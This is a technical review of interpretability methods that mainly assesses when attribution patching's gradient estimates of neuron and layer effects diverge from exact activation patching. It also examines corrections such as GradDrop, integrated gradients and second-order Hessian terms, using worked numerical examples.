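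For "calc: 36+59=", the graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit route and left the other mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2 (from 6+6), but the model answered 91. The two routes seem to be separate, but the exact output after a large intervention is hard to predict.

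Across many feature pairs, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. When the researchers made the same changes in the per-prompt substitute and in the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The evidence therefore supports short steps in the graph better than long chains, and the directions of effects are more reliable than their sizes.

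These tests are also somewhat lenient, because in the case studies the researchers usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. The interventions kept attention frozen, so the tests couldn't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

### How many connections does a neuron need?

Because neurons also have fixed weights between them, a researcher can study their connections without training a substitute. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how much of a neuron's input comes from a small number of earlier components. They split each pre-activation into

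z_k = Σ c_s (v_k·w_s) / Z + constant

where s runs over the embeddings, the earlier neurons and the coordinates of the attention heads' combined output. Here c_s is the component's activation, w_s its output direction, and Z the normalisation factor. For each target neuron, they ranked the components by the variance of their contributions over ordinary text. They kept the top few per cent and the embeddings, and replaced all the other contributions with ones based on mean activations.

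The tests covered the four GPT-2 sizes and Qwen2.5-0.5B. With only 5% of the components kept, the altered pre-activations still separated the tokens on which a neuron was active from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers (0.5 is chance). In the middle layers, keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86. The first MLP layer needed as little as 1%, because its input comes mostly from the embeddings. This fits the interpretation of GPT-2's first MLP as an extension of the token embedding.

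Keeping five per cent of connections would still leave each neuron in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small with about 2,150 inputs, out of about 43,000 upstream neurons and attention coordinates. Fewer matter on any one prompt, since most upstream neurons are nearly inactive at a given token. AUROC measures only whether active tokens rank above inactive ones, so a neuron could score well even if its activation values were wrong.

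In a harder test, Knittel and Pfister cut connections in all layers at once, which let errors build up. Average prediction quality stayed close to normal at first. The damage began to accelerate when 10% to 5% of connections remained in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and 25% to 15% in Qwen. Errors can accumulate over more layers in the larger GPT-2 models, so their higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean that each neuron depends on a larger share of its inputs. Qwen's gated neurons each have two sets of input connections, and the test cut connections in both.

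These results show that the selected connections are roughly sufficient on average text, but not that they are necessary. A component that matters only for a rare task could also have too little variance to be selected.

### Connections for one task

Arora and colleagues instead scored connections by their influence on a task. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and used RelP to estimate how much each one affects the answer through each later one. In one version, they blocked the gradient at every MLP layer between the two neurons to measure the direct effect of one on the other. In another, they let the gradient pass through those layers to measure the total effect. They also tried a version of integrated gradients.

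They kept the strongest connections and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing ones. The direct version worked best, reaching over 80% faithfulness. One likely reason is that total effects count the same influence more than once. If neuron 1 affects neuron 3 only through neuron 2, the connection from 1 to 3 gets a high total-effect score, even though the connections from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 already account for that influence. A circuit with a limited number of connections then uses some of them on duplicates.

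The paper reports the size of this circuit inconsistently. It gives about 100,000 connections, or 10% of the candidates, but also puts the number of candidates at up to 500,000, and 100,000 is 20% of that. The upper limit is correct for 1,000 neurons, which form 499,500 pairs. The 10% figure would fit if each pair were counted in both directions, but a later neuron can't affect an earlier one. Whether the circuit has 50,000 or 100,000 connections, each neuron has 50 to 100 incoming connections on average if most of the 1,000 neurons remain, which is far too many for a person to follow.

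It is also unclear how strictly the test checked individual connections. The paper's formula for scoring a circuit overwrites the neurons outside it with their means, but includes no step for overwriting connections. If the test did only that, the remaining neurons could still influence each other through connections the circuit supposedly excludes, and the 80% would mainly show that the circuit contained the right neurons. Path patching would settle this by giving each remaining neuron an input in which only its kept connections carry their original values. The masks Knittel and Pfister used already do this for ordinary text, so a similar test on the agreement task should be feasible.

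## Where does the gradient approximation fail on MLPs?

Most of the circuit studies above ranked their units with gradients instead of patching each one. The simplest gradient method, attribution patching (AtP), works well for most single neurons, but its estimate for the layer that contains them can be badly wrong.

### One backward pass for every unit

Treat the output score s as a function of one unit's value v, with later layers recomputing as v changes. If v′ is the unit's value on the second prompt, a first-order Taylor expansion around v gives

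effect(v) ≈ AtP(v) = (v′ − v) · ∂s/∂v

The gradient ∂s/∂v is the slope of the score at the unit's original value. For a neuron, both factors are single numbers. For a layer's output, they are vectors, and the dot product multiplies matching coordinates and sums the results.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the second prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the first prompt, save every activation and compute the score.
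3. Run one backward pass from the score, which gives the gradient for every activation at once.
4. For each unit, multiply the change in activation by the gradient.

AtP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is roughly four. On a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, patching each attention head at each position would take 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times as much compute as AtP. Patching each of the model's 307,200 MLP neurons at each position would take about 31 million runs, or nearly 8 million times as much compute.

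The gradient always comes from the prompt being patched, so noising and denoising use different gradients. One estimate can therefore be accurate while the other is poor.

### Neuron estimates always add up to the layer's estimate

The MLP's output is m = a_1 w_1 + … + a_n w_n + b. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to m. Neuron i affects the score only through m, so its own gradient is g·w_i. If its activation changes by δ_i, then

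AtP(neuron i) = δ_i g·w_i

Adding this up over all the neurons gives

Σ AtP(neuron i) = g·(Σ δ_i w_i) = g·(m′ − m) = AtP(layer)

The same argument works for a sparse autoencoder, provided that the error term counts as a unit. If y is the activation that the SAE decomposes and g is now the gradient with respect to y, then

Σ (f_j′ − f_j) g·d_j + g·(ε′ − ε) = g·(y′ − y)

True patch effects generally don't add up like this. When they don't, AtP can't be right about every neuron and also about the layer. If "error" means the true effect minus the estimate, then

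error(layer) = Σ error(neuron i) + [effect(layer) − Σ effect(neuron i)]

The term in brackets is the gap that interactions between neurons create. If AtP is exact for every neuron, its error for the layer equals this gap.

In the earlier two-neuron examples, each neuron adds 1 to a number s, which starts at 2, and a patch sets one or both of these contributions to 0.

| Score | One neuron: AtP | One neuron: true | Both neurons: AtP | Both neurons: true |
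|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(s − 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| min(s, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ½s² | −2 | −1.5 | −4 | −2 |
| −½(2 − s)² | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |

In the first two rows, AtP gives the exact effect of each neuron but the wrong effect for the layer. Its estimate is twice the layer's true effect when both neurons are necessary, and zero when they are redundant. In the last two rows, the score is curved rather than kinked, so AtP is also wrong about single neurons. Patching both neurons instead of one doubles the size of the patch, which quadruples the error.

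AtP can be much less accurate for a whole layer than for a single neuron because it leaves out higher-order effects. For a patch that moves the output by d, the leading omitted term is quadratic, ½ d·H d, where H is the Hessian of the score with respect to that output. Zhang and Wang split AtP's error into this term, which they treat as the dominant part, and a smaller cubic remainder. As the patch gets smaller, a quadratic error shrinks faster than the effect itself. Suppose that patching a fraction t of a layer's neurons changes the score by −2t + t². Patching the whole layer changes the score by −1, but AtP estimates −2, which is twice the true effect. If the layer has 100 equal neurons, patching one changes the score by −0.0199, and AtP estimates −0.02, an error of about 0.5%.

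The gradient estimates for a layer's neurons add up to the gradient estimate for the layer, so summing them doesn't correct the layer's estimate, even when each neuron's estimate is accurate. To measure the layer's effect, a researcher has to patch the whole layer.

The identity has some conditions:

- It holds only for signed estimates. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The neuron scores can then add up to more than the layer's score, as they do for the cancelling pair from earlier.
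- The neurons must be post-activation neurons. Estimates for the pre-activations z_i needn't add up to the layer's estimate, because the nonlinearity comes between them and the output.
- In models such as Gemma 2, which normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, the identity applies to the output before that step.
- The units must be in the same layer, though they can be at different token positions.

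The last condition matters even in a linear network. Suppose layer A adds 1 to layer B's input, and B passes this on to the score. Patching A, B, or both to 0 lowers the score by 1. AtP is exact for each layer, but the two estimates add up to −2 because A's estimate already includes its effect through B.

### Saturation at the activation function

AtP's accuracy also depends on whether the unit comes before or after the nonlinearity. For example, a GELU neuron might have a pre-activation of −3 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, so its output is about −0.004 on the first and 1.95 on the second. If the score rises one-for-one with the neuron's output, the true effect of the patch is about +1.96.

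At −3, however, GELU is almost flat, with a slope of about −0.012. The pre-activation moves by 5, so AtP on the pre-activation gives about −0.06, which has the wrong sign and is over 30 times too small in magnitude. For a ReLU neuron, the slope at −3 and the estimate are both exactly 0.

Patching in the other direction makes AtP overestimate the size of the effect. The slope at 2 is about 1.09, so AtP gives −5.4 for a true effect of −1.96. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful than misses. A researcher who patches the top-ranked units will find out that some of them don't matter, but will never patch a unit that AtP ranked near the bottom.

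If a neuron is active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, the gradient approximation can overestimate its effect under noising and miss it under denoising. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of AtP ranked components noticeably worse under denoising on IOI, and they have no satisfactory explanation. Saturation could be part of the cause, though their IOI experiments used attention components rather than neurons.

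The simplest remedy is to use the post-activation neuron a_i as the unit. AtP then multiplies the actual change in activation (+1.96 in the first example) by the gradient with respect to a_i. Kramár and colleagues did this in all their neuron experiments. They point out that this doesn't change the result of a real patch in the plain MLPs they tested, but it makes the function that AtP approximates more linear.

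In a gated MLP, the unit should be the neuron's activation after the gate, a_i = φ(z_i)u_i. Suppose φ(z_i) rises from 0.1 to 2 and u_i from 0.5 to 3, so a_i rises from 0.05 to 6. Treating the two factors separately gives an estimated rise of only 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.2, even with the exact change in φ(z_i), because it leaves out the product of the two changes. Using a_i gives the correct rise of 5.95.

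This only removes the error from the neuron's own nonlinearity. If patching a unit in an earlier layer moves our GELU neuron's input from −3 to 2, the backward pass still multiplies the gradient by −0.012 at that neuron, so AtP misses the earlier unit's effect through it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes this as a limitation of any method that uses only the slope at one point. In its example, a function rises by 0.993 over an interval, but its slope at one end is 0.034.

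For a path that ends at an MLP neuron, Kramár and colleagues suggest a partial fix. The researcher estimates the neuron's new pre-activation linearly, applies the real nonlinearity to get the new activation, and then multiplies by the gradient. This adds almost no computation for paths between two neurons, but it adds much more for paths that end at a whole MLP layer, because the calculation has to go through every neuron in that layer.

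### How well AtP ranks neurons

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP on all the MLP neurons of four Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted each neuron separately at each token position and used three kinds of prompts:

- a factual pair, in which the model has to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain" and the replacement values come from the same prompt about Beijing
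- a pair of unrelated text fragments
- 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an", such as "a pear" and "an orange"

The score was the negative log-probability of the correct next token on the clean prompt. The methods were compared by patching neurons one by one in each method's ranked order and counting how many runs it took to find the K neurons with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would take K runs.

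AtP found the top neurons with much less compute than patching in random order, random joint patches or two kinds of grouped search. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated fragments. This is reassuring because a patch between unrelated texts changes much more than the single fact isolated by a matched pair.

On the factual pair in Pythia-12B, though, AtP ranked a few important neurons far too low. Kramár and colleagues found that these misses were a small minority when they required finding only 90% of the top neurons. The neurons' own activation functions can't have caused the misses, because the experiment used post-activation neurons. The researchers attribute the misses to cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers.

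Suppose that patching a neuron changes the score by −1.00 directly and by +0.90 through later layers, for a total of −0.10. If AtP gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true effect. If the indirect effect were +0.70, the same 10% error would make AtP give −0.23 instead of −0.30. Severe misses therefore occur only when the direct and indirect effects almost cancel. McGrath and colleagues found that self-repair offsets about 70% of a loss in the middle layers, so ordinary self-repair would usually distort AtP only modestly.

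Two of the three worst misses are the neurons mentioned earlier whose direct effects were much larger than their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled. Its effects along two indirect routes may have cancelled instead, since GradDrop, a variant that blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, improved the ranking of all three.

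Near-complete cancellation depends on the exact prompts, so these misses matter less when results are averaged over many prompt pairs. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain AtP when there are many pairs and a corrected version when there is only one.

Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP ranks neurons, but not how close its estimates come to the true effect sizes. They also didn't count neurons that AtP ranks too high, because follow-up patching would reveal them. AtP is therefore a good way to choose which neurons to patch. The results are weaker support for building a circuit from every unit whose estimate passes a cut-off, without follow-up patching, because that also relies on the sizes of the estimates.

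They describe smaller components as "more numerous but more linear", which we'd expect from the quadratic error. They didn't test whole layers or windows of layers, and suggest ordinary patching for those. This is usually feasible because a model has few layers.

### Whole MLP outputs in GPT-2

Nanda compared AtP with patching for whole layers, using denoising on IOI in GPT-2 small. AtP worked badly for the residual stream and for the output of the first MLP. It worked well for the other MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the individual heads.

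He gives two reasons for the failure on the first MLP. Early in the network, the residual stream contains little besides this layer's output, so replacing that output changes much of the stream. The layer also seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so their embeddings are separate points rather than a continuous range. The gradient at the vector for "John" needn't predict what happens at the vector for "Mary", and the vectors in between don't correspond to any token.

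AtP's good results on the other eleven MLPs are weak evidence for the method, because each of those layers has only a small effect on IOI. Nanda guesses that AtP would do badly on circuits where a few MLPs matter a lot, because patching those MLPs is more likely to move important neurons out of a saturated region. Factual recall and greater-than would be better tests, since whole MLP layers have large effects on those tasks.

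Whole-layer outputs are also more likely to contain several features that have an effect only in combination. If a later neuron responds only when two features are both present, and the corrupted prompt has neither, restoring the whole output activates the neuron. But the slope at the corrupted prompt can be zero for each feature, in which case AtP estimates an effect of zero for the layer.

AtP's estimates have looked worse for connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with the effects of actually patching the connections and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes to suggest that AtP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

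The slope alone doesn't show that AtP overestimates effects. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope of true effects against estimates, multiplied by the slope of estimates against true effects, equals R², so the second slope would be 0.27 / 0.531 ≈ 0.51. By the same reasoning, AtP would make effects look half as large as they are. Both slopes are low mainly because the points are so scattered. One outlying connection provides better evidence of overestimation. When the researchers changed it gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the score followed a concave curve, and the initial slope overestimated the total change.

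Despite these poor estimates, the method identified circuits better than a slower automated search, so AtP may still be useful when its estimates are inaccurate.

A few components can cause most of the error. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of AtP's error on the test prompts. Nanda's results for layer outputs are similar, with a poor approximation for one MLP and a good one for the other eleven. The approximation can therefore be accurate on average but inaccurate for the component of interest.

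### Is layer normalisation to blame?

The normalisation steps are a plausible source of error, because each one divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on the whole stream. Nanda calls this "a particularly thorny non-linearity".

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and the model divides it by its length. On the first prompt the stream is (1, 0). Patching it to (0, 1) gives a normalised result of (0, 1). But a small step from (1, 0) towards (0, 1) shortens the vector slightly, and normalisation undoes the shortening. The linear approximation therefore keeps the first coordinate at 1 and gives (1, 1), which is a distance of 1 from the right answer.

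Nanda suggests treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which gives exactly (0, 1) in this example. For small patches, though, this can make the approximation less accurate. If the new stream is (1.1, 0.1), plain AtP gives (1, 0.1), which is about 0.01 from the true result. Holding the divisor fixed gives (1.1, 0.1), which is about 0.10 away.

Kramár and colleagues analysed a general version of this toy case. Fixing the divisor helps when the old and new streams have similar lengths but point in quite different directions, and often hurts when they are close together. Patching a neuron changes the stream only slightly, so they expect a fixed divisor to be generally unhelpful when patching neurons and more useful when patching the whole stream. They left experiments on this to others.

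Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the nonlinearity from GPT-2 small itself by replacing the varying divisor in each normalisation step with a constant, one at a time, while continuing to train the model. On text similar to its training data, the altered model's prediction loss was only 0.07 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 small given the same number of extra training steps.

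They then compared AtP with denoising patches to the residual stream before each transformer block, at each token position, on 480 IOI prompts. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over positions in each model and subtracted the altered model's sum from the control's, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalisation helped. The difference averaged −0.026 over layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Removing normalisation had no clear effect, and they conclude that AtP's errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

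Baroni and colleagues didn't test MLP outputs or neurons. But we expect normalisation to cause the most error when a patch replaces the whole stream, so if removing normalisation doesn't help there, it probably isn't the main problem for neurons either. We're less sure about the first MLP's output, because it makes up much of the early stream. The altered model also differs from the original in more than normalisation, because its other parts had time to adapt and their errors may have changed too.

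The same paper also reports the error of a common shortcut, which estimates a head's direct effect on the logits with the final divisor held fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect, and removing normalisation reduced it to zero. This is a reason not to fix the divisor for small units, but it doesn't show that plain AtP has the same problem, because AtP's gradient includes the change in the divisor to first order.

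### Does AtP fail once training has converged?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the more sweeping claim that AtP's estimates anti-correlate with measured effects in a fully trained model. McCann trained five copies of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to analyse sequences of brackets. In each copy, he compared AtP's estimates for ten components with the change in loss when he replaced each component's output with its mean. The correlation was negative in three copies (−0.218, −0.194 and −0.632) and positive in two (+0.110 and +0.585).

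The five correlations are better described as showing no consistent relationship between AtP and the measured effects than as showing an anti-correlation. They average about −0.07, and with only ten points, a correlation has to reach about ±0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The most negative one barely reaches that threshold, and the most extreme of five correlations is more likely to reach it by chance than a single one would be.

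McCann's explanation is that the gradient becomes small and noisy near a minimum of the loss. The more specific cause is probably that the models had nearly solved the task and the score was the loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, and a patch lowers that answer's logit by 10 relative to the alternatives. The log-probability falls by about 3.1, but its slope with respect to the logit before the patch is only 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, so AtP estimates a fall of 0.01. With the logit difference as the score, AtP would give the correct fall of 10. This saturation happens in the final softmax, so it affects both attention heads and MLPs.

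McCann repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M with ordinary text, which the model is far from predicting perfectly. The correlation was 0.05 across six units, each an entire transformer block, but six points are too few to rule out a strong correlation in either direction. The estimates were also 10 to 100 times too small, which is more informative. AtP may be failing here because replacing an entire block's output with its mean is a very large patch. Kramár and colleagues also used trained Pythia models with a log-probability score, and AtP ranked single neurons well, so convergence alone isn't enough to make it fail.

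## Can extra gradient evaluations or exact patches correct the estimate?

Patching one neuron takes one forward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A correction that needs a separate backward pass for every neuron therefore takes more compute than measuring the effects directly. A correction is worth using only if each extra pass improves many estimates or helps the researcher choose which units to patch.

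### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop for neurons whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats AtP's backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If AtP_k is the estimate with layer k blocked, then

GradDrop = (|AtP_1| + |AtP_2| + … + |AtP_L|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives zero.

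The neuron from the previous section has a true effect of −0.10, but AtP gives −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01 (direct plus indirect). If the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives −1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives −0.01. The GradDrop score is then (1.00 + 0.34) / 35 ≈ 0.038. This is almost four times the size of AtP's estimate, so the neuron moves up the ranking, but it is still well below the true size of 0.10. GradDrop also discards the sign, so it is better for choosing which neurons to patch than for estimating their effects.

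The correction requires L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. This takes little compute compared with patching a thousand neurons. The correction moved all three of the badly missed neurons in Pythia-12B up the ranking.

Zhang and Wang found that AtP*, which combines GradDrop with a correction for attention, reduced the error on pre-activation neurons in Pythia-410M only from 35.2% to 33.8%. But they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they say AtP* takes the same compute as plain AtP. This doesn't match the original method, so the result is weak evidence about how well that method works.

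### Two forms of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient between a unit's two values, comes in two forms. If only one neuron moves, from a to a′, then

(a′ − a) × (average of ∂s/∂a between a and a′) = s(a′) − s(a)

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right-hand side is the neuron's exact patch effect. With enough steps, IG recovers that effect however curved the score is. But S steps take S forward and S backward passes, about as much compute as 3S forward passes, and a single forward pass would give the exact effect.

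In the other form, all the units move together, so the same S steps produce scores for all of them. With enough steps, the scores for the neurons in one layer add up exactly to the layer's patch effect, unlike AtP's scores. But each neuron's gradient comes from runs in which the other neurons are also partly patched, so its score is a share of the joint effect and includes interactions.

The earlier two-neuron examples, in which a patch removes one or both contributions to s, show the difference.

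| Score | AtP for one neuron | IG, one neuron moved alone (exact effect) | IG, both moved together (each neuron's share) | Exact effect of patching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(s − 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −½ | −1 |
| min(s, 1) | 0 | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| ½s² | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| −½(2 − s)² | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

When the neurons move together, the jointly necessary pair and the redundant pair get the same scores, as they did with random joint patches. However, patching one neuron has an effect of −1 in the jointly necessary pair and 0 in the redundant pair.

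Zhang and Wang ran the one-unit form on attention heads and later, with Minxing Zheng, on MLP neurons in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. According to Zhang and Wang, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses the form in which everything moves together. Researchers shouldn't treat scores from that form as estimates of single-neuron patch effects.

### Adding the second-order term

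Zhang and Wang instead add the leading term that AtP leaves out:

corrected estimate = g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

Here δ is the change in the unit's activation, and the gradient g and the curvature matrix H are taken with respect to that activation. H is too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP):

1. Run the model forward and backward to get g, keeping the record of how the program computed it.
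2. Take the dot product g·δ, which is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, which gives Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to AtP's estimate.

The remaining error is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's size if the curvature changes smoothly along the patch. For a large patch, this error can exceed the error that the correction removes. For example, the pre-activation of the GELU neuron from the previous section moves from −3 to 2. The true effect is +1.96, and AtP gives −0.06. GELU curves slightly downwards at −3, so the second-order correction moves the estimate further from the true effect, to −0.45.

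The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, recomputes the gradient and HVP at the start of each, and adds up the results. This shrinks the error bound by a factor of K². For the GELU neuron, five steps give +1.97.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on attention heads for 14 combinations of model and task. Their error measure is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

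| Model and task | AtP | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | One-unit IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

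One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, Pythia-410M on IOI, it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a quadratic approximation. Taking at least three steps avoided the problem.

The remaining errors are surprisingly large. One-unit IG and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact patch effect as the number of steps grows. Yet both still have an error of about 41% on factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, and on IOI in Pythia-410M, the error of IG rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35. Too few steps therefore can't fully explain the errors. The corrections may have approximated a slightly different intervention from the one used to measure the true effects.

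It is also unclear which second-order correction the researchers ran. Their guarantee uses each unit's own term, which takes a separate HVP for each unit. An appendix instead describes one HVP with all the units moving at once, from which they read off every unit's correction. For unit i, that gives

½ δ_i·(Hδ)_i = ½ δ_i·H_ii δ_i + ½ Σ δ_i·H_ij δ_j, summed over all j ≠ i

The second part consists of interactions with other units, which don't belong in a single-unit effect. With the score −½(2 − s)², each neuron's own term gives the correct −0.5, but the joint calculation gives −1, the same share as IG with both neurons moving. The interactions can be large. For each of the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* divided the square root of the sum of the head's squared interaction terms by the head's own curvature. The median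 ratio was 77.

If each unit needs its own Hessian-vector product, exact patching is a strong alternative. Zhang and Wang call one-unit integrated gradients infeasible for Llama 3.1 8B because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. With 10 steps, it takes about 30 times as much compute as patching each head, so exact patching should take roughly 20 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

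### Does the error come from the neuron or from later layers?

The gains depend heavily on the unit patched. The table shows median relative errors from another set of experiments by Zhang and Wang, mostly on factual prompts with one token replaced at random. The reductions are medians over prompts, so they don't exactly match reductions calculated from the other two columns.

| Unit | Model | AtP | One HVP step | Reduction |
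|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63% |
| Pre-activation | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 67% |
| Pre-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 56% |
| Post-activation neuron | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7% |
| Post-activation neuron | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2% |
| MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% | 68% |

In the Pythia models, patching a neuron's pre-activation is equivalent to patching its post-activation. Plain AtP on post-activations is the better option for these models because it is more accurate than corrected AtP on pre-activations and needs no second backward pass.

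Zhang and Wang conclude that AtP's error comes mainly from the network after the patched unit, not from the unit's own nonlinearity. The chain rule separates the two sources. For a neuron with activation a = φ(z),

∂²s/∂z² = φ″(z) · ∂s/∂a + φ′(z)² · ∂²s/∂a²

The first term comes from the neuron's activation function and is scaled by how strongly the score responds to the neuron. The second comes from curvature in the later network.

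Their test of local curvature compares ∂²s/∂z² with φ″(z) alone, leaving out the factor ∂s/∂a. Suppose φ″(z) is 0.5, ∂s/∂a is 0.02, the pre-activation moves by 1, and the later network is linear. The activation function then causes all the curvature, and the right correction is ½ × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. The local formula gives 0.25, which is 50 times too large. The missing factor would explain why this formula produced errors above 750% in their experiments.

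The missing factor, ∂s/∂a, also explains why a near-zero correlation between the two curvatures isn't informative. Its sign can vary from neuron to neuron, so φ″(z) alone might not predict the score's curvature even if the later network were linear. The score's much larger curvature is therefore weaker evidence of downstream nonlinearity than it seems. Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the path after a neuron is linear, but that would make the first term more important.

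Comparing pre- and post-activations is a better test of where the error comes from. AtP on a post-activation neuron can be wrong only because of the later network, whereas AtP on a pre-activation can also be wrong because of the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error is 35.4% for pre-activations and 6.2% for post-activations, with the same number of measurements for each. So for single neurons, most of the error seems to come from the activation function, contrary to the paper's claim. The 56% to 67% gains on pre-activations don't distinguish the two sources, because the HVP includes terms for both.

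The claim fits whole MLP outputs much better. This output comes after the layer's nonlinearity, so the 45.6% error in Qwen must come from later computation. This agrees with the expectation that AtP is less accurate for a layer than for one of its neurons.

AtP's estimates for sparse autoencoder features may also need little correction. On IOI, its estimates for about 2,500 features at each of two points in GPT-2 small's residual stream had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects. The second-order term reduced the average error by 81% to 86%, but the original estimates were good enough for most purposes.

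### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δ·Hδ| / |g·δ|

A higher R means a less reliable estimate, despite the score's name. When R is close to 1, the first omitted term is about as large as the estimate. For the GELU neuron, R is about 6.5, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, even though adding the second-order term makes the estimate worse.

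The researchers tested R on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with relative errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large.

They recommend computing R for every unit and applying the second-order correction only to those it flags. On GPT-2 IOI, they report that this captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But computing R already requires δ·Hδ, and adding half of that to the estimate takes almost no extra compute. R is better used to decide which units to patch exactly or correct in several steps.

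### Spending exact patches on the top-ranked units

Kramár and colleagues use the name verification for patching AtP's top-ranked units exactly, which can't reveal an important unit that AtP ranked too low.

To put an upper bound on what the ranking could have missed, the researchers apply subsampling, which patches random sets of units together, to the remaining units. The variation between runs gives a standard error for each unit's estimated effect. They then look for the smallest effect size θ they can rule out for every remaining unit.

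Suppose the hardest unit to rule out has an estimated effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02. At 99% confidence, a one-sided test rules out any effect above about 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.057. If every other unit passes the test at that value, the researcher can conclude that no remaining unit has an effect larger than 0.057. More runs reduce the standard error and tighten the bound.

Kramár and colleagues tried this on the units outside AtP*'s top 1,024. In one case, AtP* had missed one unit with a large effect, and the bound approached that unit's true effect fairly early. In another case, which used many prompt pairs, AtP* had missed no unit with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. With many pairs, this check takes much less compute than verification, because each random patch can use a different pair, whereas verifying 1,024 units takes 1,024 runs on every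 pair.

The bound depends on the assumption that effects are additive. If a unit has an effect of −1, its interactions with other units sum to +2, and each set contains half the units, the unit's expected estimate is −1 + ½ × 2 = 0. More runs would then make the researcher more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the unit is unimportant.

### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

An exact patch also reveals AtP's error for that unit, which may help to correct other units. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes a method called Guided-AP. For each MLP layer and prompt, it spends 256 exact patches:

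1. Rank the neurons by the size of AtP's estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group, 64 in all, and record the true effect minus AtP's estimate.
3. Take the median of these 64 errors.
4. Use the other 192 patches to verify the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate for every neuron that remains unpatched.

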